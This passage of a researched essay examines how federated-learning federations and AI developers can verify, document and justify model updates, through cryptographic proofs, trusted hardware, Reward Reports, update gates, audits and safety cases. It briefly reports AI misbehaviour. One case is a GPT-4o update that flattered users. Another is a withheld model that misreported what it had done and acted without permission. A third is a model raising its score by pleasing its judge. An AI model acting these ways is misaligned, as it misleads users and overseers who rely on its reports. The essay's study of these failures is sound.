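The coordinator receives 3, −1 and 10 and learns only that the updates add up to 12. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range, so that the value sent reveals nothing about the update. They must also handle lost messages. If hospital 3's value never arrives, the other two values add up to 2 instead of 5, the sum of those hospitals' updates, because the masks they share with hospital 3 no longer cancel. The remaining clients then have to help the coordinator remove those masks.

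The coordinator sees only the sum, so it can't filter updates by client. A sum of 12 could also come from 4, 4 and 4 or from −50, 3 and 59, so the coordinator can't compute a median or find an outlier. It can't attribute faults either. If hospital 3 sends 700, the sum is 705, and the coordinator can discard the round but doesn't know which hospital to ask about it. It also can't show who shaped the objective. It can record that all three hospitals took part, but if hospital 3 takes 40 training steps instead of 10, the coordinator can't tell from the sum that hospital 3's update was larger.

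Secure aggregation doesn't fully guarantee privacy either. Eichner and colleagues describe how an operator could invent most of the clients. If hospitals 1 and 2 were fakes that always sent zero, the sum would be 7, which is hospital 3's update. Outsiders also can't verify what the server does. According to Daly and colleagues, phone owners in Google's older system could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they had no way to check the software on the server.

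### Signed records and FactSheets

One remedy is for every party to sign a record of what it did. Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, base theirs on FactSheets, documents in which the provider of an AI service describes how it created, trained and deployed the service. Their version for federated learning collects the facts during training:

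1. The project owner specifies the model, the aggregation rule and the settings, along with the checks that an auditor will want to see.
2. Each party signs a statement of the specification it uses, a digital fingerprint of its dataset and the way it prepared the data.
3. In every round, the coordinator signs what it sent to each party. Each party signs what it received, how it trained and what it returned.
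4. The coordinator signs a list of the updates it combined.
5. Software compares these statements with the checks and presents the results in a FactSheet.

The statements go into a shared ledger, which makes later tampering easy to detect. If the coordinator claims to have used hospital 3's update but hospital 3 signed a different one, their statements won't match. Another check can test whether all parties took part in the same number of rounds.

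Baracaldo and colleagues built a prototype for local government in Germany. Cities invite residents to submit problems and suggestions online, and a shared model sorts the texts into categories so that they reach the right office sooner. The texts may contain private information, and the cities have no legal basis for exchanging them. The sample records list five parties, ten rounds and Krum as the aggregation rule. According to one entry, the coordinator selected update 4 in round 5. Since Krum keeps a single update, an auditor who can match that number to a city knows whose data determined the model in that round. A city would need this kind of evidence if the model began to misroute its residents' complaints. The prototype shows that software can collect the evidence, but not whether a council or its residents would act on it.

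Signatures prove who made a statement but not that it is true, so one still has to trust the parties to report honestly and to protect their signing keys. The main drawback is reduced privacy, because the coordinator records the individual replies it used and the prototype also stores the exchanged models, though in encrypted form. Baracaldo and colleagues leave the trade-off between privacy and transparency to future work.

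Records can also describe the condition of a client's data. Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, note that neither secure nor robust aggregation reveals whether a client's local data pipeline was sound. In their system, clients issue signed summaries of whether their data are fresh and complete and whether the format has changed. Such summaries might have alerted the coordinator to hospital 3's new scanner. The prototype has only two participants, and its scores don't yet affect whose updates count. It also signs with HMAC, which requires the checker to hold the signer's secret key, so an outside arbiter couldn't tell which of the two had written a disputed record.

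### Sealed updates that someone can open later

A federation can log sealed updates instead of readable ones. In a Pedersen commitment, a client publishes

C = mG + oH

where m is the update, o is a random number, and G and H are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out how H relates to G. The random number hides m, and the client can't later pretend that it had committed to something else.

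Commitments can also be added. If the three hospitals publish 2G + 4H, 3G + 1H and 7G + 9H, anyone can compute the total, 12G + 14H. If the coordinator then announces that the updates sum to 12 and the random numbers to 14, everyone can confirm that this matches the total. To announce 11 instead, the coordinator would need a different number in front of H that gives the same total, which it can't find. The check therefore proves that the coordinator added correctly, without revealing any single update.

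In a dispute, an arbiter can ask the hospitals to open their commitments. If the sum was 705 and the opened values are 2, 3 and 700, the arbiter can see who sent the outlier, but not why. Opening only some of the commitments gives little protection in a small federation, because once hospitals 1 and 2 have opened theirs, anyone can subtract those values from the sum to find hospital 3's update.

A federation can also hide its members' identities. With a group signature, a client proves that it belongs to the federation without revealing which member it is. In some versions, a manager holds a key that reveals the signer. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) suggest a version without such a key, combined with a test that detects when a member signs twice in the same round. This protects members from exposure, but it also prevents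 anyone from using the signature to identify who sent a harmful update.

A federation that wants a key for disputes has to trust whoever holds it. If a majority vote were enough to use the key, hospitals 1 and 2 could expose hospital 3 whenever they agreed to. The members could split the key so that revealing a member's identity requires an outside arbiter, and agree beforehand on what counts as a dispute, such as a sudden rise in missed fractures at any one hospital.

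### Protected hardware with a public log

The special server hardware in Google's new Gboard system is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the operator can't read. Its processor can sign a statement identifying the software that runs inside. The system builds on a design by Eichner and colleagues and works as follows:

1. A phone receives a policy that lists the programs allowed to process its data.
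2. The phone checks that the policy appears in a public log, along with the software that will guard the decryption keys. It then encrypts its data and uploads them.
3. The guarding software, which itself runs in protected hardware, gives the keys only to programs on the list.
4. The operator sees only the results that the program releases. The program adds random noise to them so that they reveal little about any one phone.

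The policy contains the full text of the training program, so even people without a participating phone can read it. The system also prevents some reruns. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume only from a state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205, so the operator can't go back to round 150 and release a different result.

Such hardware could restore filtering by client. A program inside it can compute a median or compare each client's loss, and release only the combined model. The policy determines whether the program may also identify the client it rejected.

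Google has lost little performance by using the system. Daly and colleagues report that an English keyboard model took three weeks to train instead of two months, with a privacy budget a third as large. This budget limits how much a model can reveal about any one device. Most of the gain probably comes from gathering the uploads before training starts, which lets the program spread each device's contributions as far apart as possible. The largest model so far has had 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need protected graphics processors.

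Users must trust the chip maker and trust somebody to read the published programs. Eichner and colleagues exclude from their threat model attacks by people with physical access to the machines, attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory patterns, and flaws in the processor. The server's hardware also does not verify that uploaded data are genuine, since most phones have no comparable protection for the software that prepares the data.

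The public log was designed to prove privacy, and it is less suitable for tracing a change of objective. A program may load parameters while it runs, and these don't have to be public. Auditors can still confirm that the privacy guarantee holds whatever the parameters are. But if a program read the weight given to each dialect from such a parameter, Google could change the effective objective without a new entry in the log.

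Stronger privacy would make a change harder to trace. The operator can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses, which helps to reconstruct the effective weights. Daly and colleagues propose hiding this information to improve the provable privacy guarantee. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one of their examples. Once they have expired, an auditor can read the program but can't repeat the training on the same data.

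### Proofs of filtering and aggregation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It relies on mathematical assumptions instead of a chip maker's promises. Lesaignoux and colleagues use such proofs to show that a coordinator filtered and combined updates by the declared rule:

1. Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to it.
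2. The coordinator measures how closely each update's direction agrees with the average direction.
3. It drops the updates whose agreement is below a threshold and averages the others.
4. It publishes proofs that it calculated the agreement, applied the threshold and took the average correctly.

The threshold can be a fixed number or the average agreement. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 send updates in the direction (1, 0) and hospital 3 sends one in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their agreements with the average direction are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.81, which average 0.91. If that average is the threshold, the coordinator drops hospital 3, even if all three hospitals are honest, and can prove that it followed the rule. At least one client always falls below an average threshold unless all the values are equal. Lesaignoux and colleagues recognise that this could exclude up to half of the honest clients and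 describe an additional test for whether any split is necessary.

The protocol also conceals from clients whether the coordinator rejected their updates, because attackers could use that information to craft updates just inside the threshold. This is sensible for security but bad for accountability, since Hospital 3 could verify that the coordinator applied the rule without ever finding out that the rule excluded it. A federation that adopted the protocol would need another way to warn an honest hospital, such as separate test results for each site.

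In tests with several attacks, the method lost less than 4 percent accuracy on average, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes. The coordinator still sees every update in readable form because Lesaignoux and colleagues left secure aggregation out of scope. *PRoVeFL* (2026) aims to combine privacy, robustness and verification by computing on encrypted updates, but its verification assumes that at least one server is honest.

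Other recent systems prove smaller parts of the process. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lets clients prove that the shared model's loss on their own data is below a threshold. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), participants prove results on private validation examples. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for hospitals, the coordinator proves that it accumulated the updates correctly.

| System | What the measured proof covers | Time to produce it |
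|---|---|---|
| *ZKP-FedEval* | One client's loss on handwritten digits | 0.4–0.5 seconds |
| *ZK-HybridFL* | Ten validation examples in a network of about 3,600 parameters | 3.2 seconds on an ordinary processor, 0.5 on a graphics processor |
| *zkFL-Health* | The coordinator's accumulation steps for a model of 8 million parameters | 45 seconds on a graphics processor, about 10 minutes on an ordinary one |

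A hospital federation that trains for a few hours a month has time for any of these, but the times aren't comparable because the proofs cover different things. The 45 seconds is short for a model of that size only because the proof omits most of the computation, for which *zkFL-Health* relies on protected hardware. Its users therefore have to trust both the mathematics and the chip maker. In *ZK-HybridFL*, the proof covers the network's calculations, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of computation.

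### Proofs of training

Proving that a model resulted from a declared training program is much harder, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the ones before, and much of it is random (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published proving times. Kaizen, a system that proves each training step, needs 882 seconds per step for an image network of 10 million parameters, so a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove. Proving that training had respected a privacy guarantee took 100 hours for a classifier with only 41,000 parameters.

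Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it came about:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the model's parameters.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them.
4. The developer proves what the committed model scores on those texts, without revealing its parameters.

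Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to each of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but this is done only once per model. They added up the proving times from measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs of 512 tokens, so a complete system might be slower.

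This kind of proof suits a federation that wants to compare every update with a reference version, because the developer can prove that the new model improves on an earlier, committed one. The developer can also prove the difference in loss between two groups. But the developer sees the test texts, and a hospital may not be allowed to share its patients' records for this purpose. In *ZKP-FedEval* the records stay at the hospital, but someone then has to make sure that the hospital doesn't choose only its easiest cases.

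The proof also would not show how the model was trained, including whether the developer had used hospital 3's data, switched to another aggregation rule for a week or trained on users' ratings. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

### An experiment with false evidence

In *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Janardhan, Karthick and colleagues at Infosys (2026) tested what happens when participants lie about their results. They simulated ten participants that jointly trained a simple model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With each update, a participant sent a signed report on its model's fairness and the consistency of its explanations. The fairness score was 1 minus the gap between the shares of men and women the model classed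 as high earners.

A verifier recalculated both scores on a separate, trusted dataset. If a reported score differed from the recalculated one by more than 0.0241, the verifier excluded the update. For milder problems, such as a fairness gap above 0.10, it reduced the participant's weight.

In one scenario, two participants raised their reported scores by 0.25, capped at 1. They made 250 false reports over 25 rounds and five repetitions. The full system caught all of them, while a version without the verifier caught none. Checking took about 174 milliseconds per round, compared with 4 milliseconds for plain federated averaging.

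The result of zero was inevitable because the version without a verifier accepted the reports without checking them. The perfect score is also limited evidence, because the exaggerations it was tested on were large. Models trained by honest participants had a fairness gap of about 0.175, so a typical dishonest participant would have reported a score of 1 instead of 0.825, an exaggeration seven times the tolerance. A participant that inflated its score by 0.02 would have gone unnoticed.

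When all ten participants were honest and had similar data, the system still intervened against them in 99.76 percent of cases. Relaxing the permitted fairness gap from 0.10 to 0.15 reduced this only to 98.8 percent, because the ordinary model exceeded both limits. The rule therefore penalized each participant for a defect of the shared model. This did little to repair the defect, because if every participant loses about the same amount of weight, their relative weights stay the same. Even when two participants had biased data, the fairness gap was 0.181 with the full system and 0.186 with plain averaging.

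When honest participants had different kinds of data, the system intervened in 76 percent of cases. In the final round it excluded 15 of 50 honest participants (ten in each of five repetitions), 11 of them because their reports did not match the verifier's figures. The mismatch probably arose because their own data gave different scores from the trusted dataset. If the same 11-in-50 rate held in a federation where two of ten members lied, the verifier would accuse those two and, on average, 1.8 of the eight honest members. Nearly half of the accused would be innocent, and Hospital 3, with its unusual patients, would be an obvious candidate for a false accusation.

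The experiment supports the conclusion that self-reported scores are worth little unless someone recalculates them. It is much weaker evidence of how well verification would work in a real federation. The participants told only one crude lie, and the experiment assumed that the verifier, the server and the dataset used for checking could be trusted. Plain averaging also withstood the simulated malicious updates, with 84.07 percent accuracy against 84.04 for the full system, so the experiment couldn't show that the extra checks protect a model. The 174-millisecond time is for a model so simple that a short formula can explain its predictions, and a deep network would need slower methods.

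The verifier also needs every participant's individual update, so a federation can't simply add it to secure aggregation. The federation could run the verifier inside protected hardware, but it would still have to find a trusted dataset that represents all its members.

### A valid proof of a bad rule

All these methods check what happened against what somebody declared. Suppose the three hospitals declare the median as their aggregation rule. Each hospital signs its records and commits to its updates, the program runs in protected hardware, its code appears in a public log, and the coordinator proves that it computed every median correctly. In the earlier example, the model settles at 0 and hospital 3's loss is 72. If the hospitals had declared the mean instead, the coordinator's proofs would be equally valid, but hospital 3's loss would be 32.

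The proofs still help hospital 3, because it no longer has to wonder whether the coordinator secretly changed the rule. It can focus on arguing that the rule is unfair to its patients, which no proof of execution can settle. Similarly, a proof that OpenAI trained GPT-4o in April 2025 with exactly the reward in its code would not have stopped the model from flattering its users.

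## What evidence would justify a change

The hospitals can prove that they followed the median rule without having a good reason to use it. Whether they have one depends on the attack they fear, the patients they serve and the alternatives available, and people can gather evidence about each of these. But "the change is justified" is too broad a claim to test all at once. For example, the minutes of a board meeting can show that somebody approved a new rule, but not whether the rule improves the predictions.

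### Seven claims behind one change

Suppose hospital 3 sends several odd updates, and the coordinator suspects an attack and proposes replacing the mean with the median. Its argument depends on seven claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed: only the aggregation rule, which cuts hospital 3's weight from 33 percent to zero | The old and new code, and the effective weights from the log of each round | Somebody changed the learning rate in the same week |
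| Why: somebody is attacking through hospital 3 | Traces of a break-in, or updates that training on the hospital's real data can't reproduce | A new scanner explains the odd updates |
| Authority: the board approved the change | A recorded vote under the members' agreement | The coordinator switched first and asked later |
| Gains and losses: no hospital's real patients lose | Results for each hospital and each group of patients, on checked records | Real patients at hospital 3 get worse predictions |
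| Comparison: the new model is at least as good as the reference version | Results of both models on the same new cases | The coordinator compared it only with last month's model |
| Reversal: the hospitals can undo the change | A stored copy of the old model and a successful trial of restoring it | Hospital 3 has since left and withdrawn its data |
| Expiry: the evidence still applies | An end date, and a list of events that would end it sooner | One of those events has happened |

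Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for a failure in another. A unanimous vote doesn't turn a new scanner into an attack.

The claims also depend on each other. In the earlier example, the median raises hospital 3's loss from 32 to 72. That increase counts against the median if the hospital's records are genuine, but if an attacker has replaced them, the 72 only measures how badly the model fits false records. The coordinator has to establish the reason for the change, for example by sending someone to check a sample of records on site, before anyone can interpret the losses.

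The reason for a change is also the easiest claim to invent afterwards. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) describe a similar problem with the environmental impact statements that a 1970 US law requires for major public projects. Officials assessed effects piecemeal, and the statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account for them. A federation can guard against this by recording, before it trains the new model, why it wants the change, what it expects to happen and which result would count as failure.

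### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that would hold much of this evidence. The designers of a system write it before release and keep revising it afterwards. It has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, whom to contact and the period during which a given reward applies.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures in the reward, the measures that designers watch but leave out of it, and known ways of gaming it.
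3. Institutional interface: whom the system affects, and whether they can contest what it does.
4. Implementation: how the designers built the reward, how often they retrain, and which data they reweight, filter or discard.
5. Evaluation: the tests before and after release, and the standards the system has to meet.
6. System maintenance: when the designers will next revise the report, which events would make them do so sooner, and a change log.

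The change log records each update, its date and the reason for it in light of earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the key difference between their reports and other kinds of documentation. None of the six sections requires a fixed reference version or a way to undo an update, so a federation would have to add both.

A simpler option would be to publish a new model card with every version. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why a series of model cards would not be enough. First, successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm, and designers should reflect on that explicitly. Second, model cards don't record why the designers chose a method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds. Third, users often reach a model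 through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

The second reason is the strongest. If three successive cards gave the fracture model's accuracy at hospital 3 as 88, 86 and 84 percent, a reader could see the decline but not that the coordinator had tightened its filter, or why. The first reason is weaker, because anyone who compares those cards can see the decline. Mehta and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that Reward Reports don't track performance on key measures over time. They suggest adding a standard set of tests such as HELM, which scores language models on seven measures, including accuracy and toxicity. Gilbert, who helped invent Reward Reports, co-wrote both papers. A federation would need both the log, to record its reasons, and the repeated tests, to measure the trend.

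The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve through its users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from Meta's publications and from correspondence with the designers. Several entries concern the effective objective:

- The chatbot might be meant to keep up a conversation, to learn from feedback, or to do some of both within safety limits. Meta could still reinterpret or reorder these goals after release.
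- A program sorted users into adversarial and ordinary ones, and its verdict determined whose feedback entered the training data.
- Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model, or how it would weigh users' feedback against labels from paid raters. The raters agreed with users about 70 percent of the answers that users liked and 79 percent of those they disliked, so the weighting could matter.
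- A user who objected to an answer could do little more than vote it down.

An outsider who read only test scores would have missed all of this. The inventors also wrote reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, and they invited others to contribute more. But these demonstrations can't show whether a company would use such a report to refuse an update.

Experience with compulsory documents is discouraging. China required the social network Weibo to file a document about the algorithm behind its list of popular searches. Two scholars cited by Mehta and colleagues read the published part and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. Canada's questionnaire for government systems consists largely of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high. A change log with entries like "improved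 model quality" would be just as uninformative.

### Twenty small updates

Small losses add up over repeated updates, as in the earlier example of twelve monthly updates. If each update is allowed to be up to 2 percent less accurate than the previous one, accuracy after 20 updates can be as little as 0.98²⁰ = 0.668 of the original, a loss of about 33 percent.

Comparing each update with the reference version limits the total loss to 2 percent. It also needs less data, because large differences are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose the reference model detects 90 percent of fractures and the three hospitals together see 120 fractures a month. The table shows how many fractures the hospitals need to tell a worse model from the reference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of missing the decline.

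| Fall in detection rate | Fractures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,640 | 22 months |
| 4 points | 710 | 6 months |
| 8 points | 200 | Less than 2 months |

Testing both models on the same patients usually reduces these numbers, but the pattern remains. A federation that retrains every month can't reliably detect a fall of 2 points between one version and the next. If four such falls add up to 8 points, it can detect the total within two months, provided it kept the old model.

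The federation has to run the reference version on current cases, since its old score may reflect patients who were easier to diagnose. The reference also becomes a low standard as it ages. If a new drug has made it useless, a new model can beat it and still be bad, so the federation also needs a minimum level of performance. Eventually the federation will have to replace the reference. That decision should require evidence for all seven claims, because a coordinator that moved the reference forward every month would be back to comparing each model with its predecessor.

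Errors in testing accumulate too. If a harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a test that passes only 0.26 percent of harmful updates. In the example with a 2-point fall, such a test needs about 4,900 fractures instead of 2,640.

This calculation assumes that all 20 updates are harmful. If only one in ten is harmful, the chance that at least one harmful update gets through falls from 64 to about 10 percent. But some operators release far more than 20 updates. At Cursor's top speed of one checkpoint every five hours, an operator would release 1,752 a year. Even if only one in a hundred were harmful, the chance of at least one getting through would be 58 percent.

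Independence is also a generous assumption. A 5 percent pass rate may be an average over harms the test always catches and harms it never catches. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, so running the same tests 20 times would not have helped.

### Fresh cases for every decision

Test data lose their value when operators use them to choose among models. Suppose the coordinator trains 20 versions that are all 90 percent accurate and tests each on 400 cases. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average 92.8 percent. The coordinator will believe it has found an improvement of nearly 3 points, but the chosen version will score about 90 percent on 400 new cases.

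Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation the "selection tax". They study searches in which a model predicts the quality of each candidate, such as a new material or a neural network, so that researchers can run fewer expensive experiments. If the model's errors average zero and have a spread of σ, the best-looking of N candidates is overrated by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. For the 20 versions, this limit is 5.2 points. The tax grows slowly with N.

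A related mistake is to check candidates at random and then use the best-looking one. Suppose that one version in a hundred looks much better than it is. A random check will usually miss such a version, but a pool of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and a coordinator who always picks the top scorer may well pick it. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend letting the program choose from many pools and running the resource-intensive test only on its choices. In 432 trials, such an audit, when measured with a large budget, predicted how well the searches would perform, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. A standard measure of average accuracy did much worse, with correlations as low as 0.33.

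The coordinator should keep some cases out of training and model selection, use them for one decision, and then add them to the training data. Small hospitals will find this difficult because each case can serve as fresh evidence only once, and Hospital 3, for example, sees only about 12 fractures a month. Making fewer, larger updates would leave more cases for testing each one.

### Audits that expire

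An approval can become invalid even if nobody made a mistake. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. In all 16 runs, graduates of elite universities received more money.

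The bias persisted as the models changed. A year after the first audit, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for elite graduates was only about four fifths as large as before. The successors of the other models showed the same preference to different degrees, and one showed it in whether it invested at all rather than in how much it invested.

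Facchini distinguishes two causes. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, for instance by altering its safety filters, but keeps the model's name. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but broke that promise in both cases Facchini could check. New York City nevertheless accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

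The evidence for version drift comes from a single model, since only one survived under its old name. The 2025 conclusion that these models favour elite graduates still held in 2026, but the size of the effect had changed. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year, and attaching a version number to every answer. A hospital that receives its model from a coordinator needs the version number for the same reason as a company that rents a model.

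Evidence can also expire when the objective changes. Ma and Zhao treat validation as a licence for one model, one task and one use that lapses when the model is retrained or the data shift. They prove that a scoring method picks a candidate within ε of the best from every pool if and only if it never ranks a candidate above one whose true value is more than ε higher. This condition is close to the ranking criterion for objectives.

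In the earlier example, model B is better with all three hospitals and model A is better once hospital 3 has left. A test that perfectly predicts the average loss over all three will still rank B above A after the departure, which is correct for the old objective but wrong for the new one. Ma and Zhao did not run an experiment in which the objective changed, but this conclusion follows from their criterion.

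### Two experiments with automatic gates

When updates come every few hours, people can't review the evidence for each one. Operators can instead use a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed change by a fixed rule.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a gate in a simulated credit business. A program screens customers and flags those with, say, a large stake held by someone on an official list. Then the supervisor relaxes the rule, so the program flags too many people. Another program proposes repairs to the "harness", the instructions and settings around the model, whose own parameters stay fixed. The gate admits a repair if it meets two conditions:

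- It significantly reduces the kind of error that prompted it.
- It turns at most 0.5 percent of previously correct decisions into wrong ones.

In 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of them increased errors on past cases that the gate had not used. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In more than half of the runs, the program ended up missing over 10 percent of the customers it should have flagged.

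The simpler check failed because staff reviewed every flagged customer but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so they saw the false alarms but not most of the misses. The easiest way to reduce the errors they saw was to stop flagging people. In one set of runs, the program's false-alarm rate was as low as a perfect repair's, but it missed 80 percent of the customers it should have flagged.

A rejected proposal to ignore names on official lists shows how the second condition works. The change would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, an excellent result by the first condition, but it would also have reversed 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9 percent).

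When Akhtyamov left the old rule's labels on the past cases, the gate erred in the other direction and rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. The correct repair was a mistake under the old rule, so a person has to write the new rule and relabel the past cases before the gate can work. For a federation, this means that results under the old objective can show who loses from a deliberate change of objective, but they can't show whether to make it. Someone with authority has to decide that first.

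In the hardest setting, random noise pushed the correct repair over the 0.5 percent limit, and the program recovered in only five of ten runs. With a 1 percent limit, it recovered in all ten, and the gate still admitted nothing harmful.

The zero harmful admissions are weaker evidence than they appear. Akhtyamov notes that the cases used for checking came from the same stream as the gate's own cases and followed the same rule, so a change that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. Even with better cases, zero harmful changes in 144 independent admissions would be compatible with a true harmful rate of 2 percent. The simulation contained no language model, and its list of possible repairs always included the right one. It shows that a gate can stop one well-understood failure, but it is weak evidence about retraining, which changes the parameters that must stay fixed in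 Akhtyamov's design.

The second experiment used a real agent, a publicly available program that answers questions about company accounts, and its result was less comforting. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the agent seven times on 18 questions without changing anything, and the number of marking criteria it met ranged from 105 to 123 out of 149.

They then let an optimisation program propose changes. Under its accuracy setting, the gate promoted a change if a single run scored at least one percentage point higher than the run before, as long as the cost didn't rise by more than half. A one-point difference is far below the noise between runs. Galeone and colleagues list five pairs of back-to-back identical runs, and in two of them the second run would have passed as an improvement. The spread of all seven runs suggests that a change with no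 effect would pass about 43 percent of the time.

Before looking at nine questions they had set aside, they wrote down what would count as a real improvement. The table gives the final version's results under each goal.

| Goal of the optimisation | Change in accuracy on new questions (95% interval) | Cost on new questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.5 points (−5.3 to +7.2) | 108% of the original (84 to 151) |
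| Cost | −3.7 points (−8.9 to +1.1) | 34% of the original (22 to 58) |

The accuracy version had gained 14 points on the original 18 questions, but almost all of that gain disappeared. The cost saving was real and came mostly from the agent's switch to a cheaper model for reading documents.

Galeone and colleagues describe the cheaper version's accuracy as within noise of the original. That is true, but nine questions can't rule out a loss of almost 9 points. An operator who had promised to lose no more than 2 points would not have had the evidence to release this version. Any gate that passes an update when tests show no significant decline, like Cursor's, has the same problem, because a smaller test is more likely to miss a real decline. A better rule would require evidence that the loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

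### One measure as both goal and audit

Akhtyamov lists "objective capture" among the dangers that a gate has to avoid. It occurs when the same judge supplies both the goal of the optimisation and the evidence that the optimisation worked. Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for pleasing the judge:

| Version | Quality | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 2 | 82 |
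| New | 74 | 10 | 84 |

If training selects a new version because it scores higher on a metric, an audit that uses the same metric can report a 2-point improvement even when quality has fallen by 6 points. Adding test cases would make the audit's estimate more precise but would not correct this error. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

Ma and Zhao prove that a search allowed to count a model's own predictions as measurements will in some cases certify the wrong candidate with certainty, without ever running an experiment. Their remedy is to use predictions to choose what to try next, but to base every conclusion on true evaluations. Wrong predictions then waste effort but can't corrupt the result.

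Many objectives can't be checked against a known outcome. A hospital can wait to see who has a fracture, but nobody can measure a chatbot's helpfulness in the same way. Galeone and colleagues used one language model to mark both the practice questions and the final ones, so a change that exploited that model's quirks could have passed both. Their cost figures don't have this weakness, since they come from the providers' prices. Where no direct measurement exists, operators can at least audit with a measure that the training never used, and keep it out of the reward afterwards. If they later add that measure to the reward, they need another one for the audit.

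### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long relied on them. Whoever writes a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can challenge a specific step.

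*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this to an AI system that learns honesty by debating. The case has four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become significantly less honest during use.
4. The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

The third claim relies on continued training after release, so retraining is part of the evidence for safety, and stopping it could invalidate the case. The sketch also lists research problems that must be solved before its argument is convincing.

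OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes making such arguments earlier. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

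A developer can test a model before releasing it, but cannot test the model that a training run will produce before the run. The case for the run therefore has to rest on the behaviour of earlier checkpoints and on the safeguards around the run, and the evidence about behaviour becomes more out of date with every training step. The case is much stronger if the developer also states which results would stop the run.

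By November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and public release), with a safety review before a model advances. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it is part of the organisation it judges.

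OpenAI has based at least one decision on the kind of comparison that a reference version allows. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Thezvi comments that fully adopting OpenAI's safety-case proposal would be far better than present practice, though perhaps still not enough.

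### Delay as a source of harm

Keeping the current model can cause harm, which people who demand evidence for a change often overlook. If patients have changed and the model has not, each month of testing means more wrong predictions. A rule that slows every repair also leaves existing faults in place for longer.

In Akhtyamov's simulation, each approach adapted to a change of moderate size. The table shows how many more errors each made while adapting than a perfect repair on the first day would have made.

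| Approach | Ownership threshold raised | Fewer grounds for flagging | Ownership calculated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 498 | 780 | 498 |
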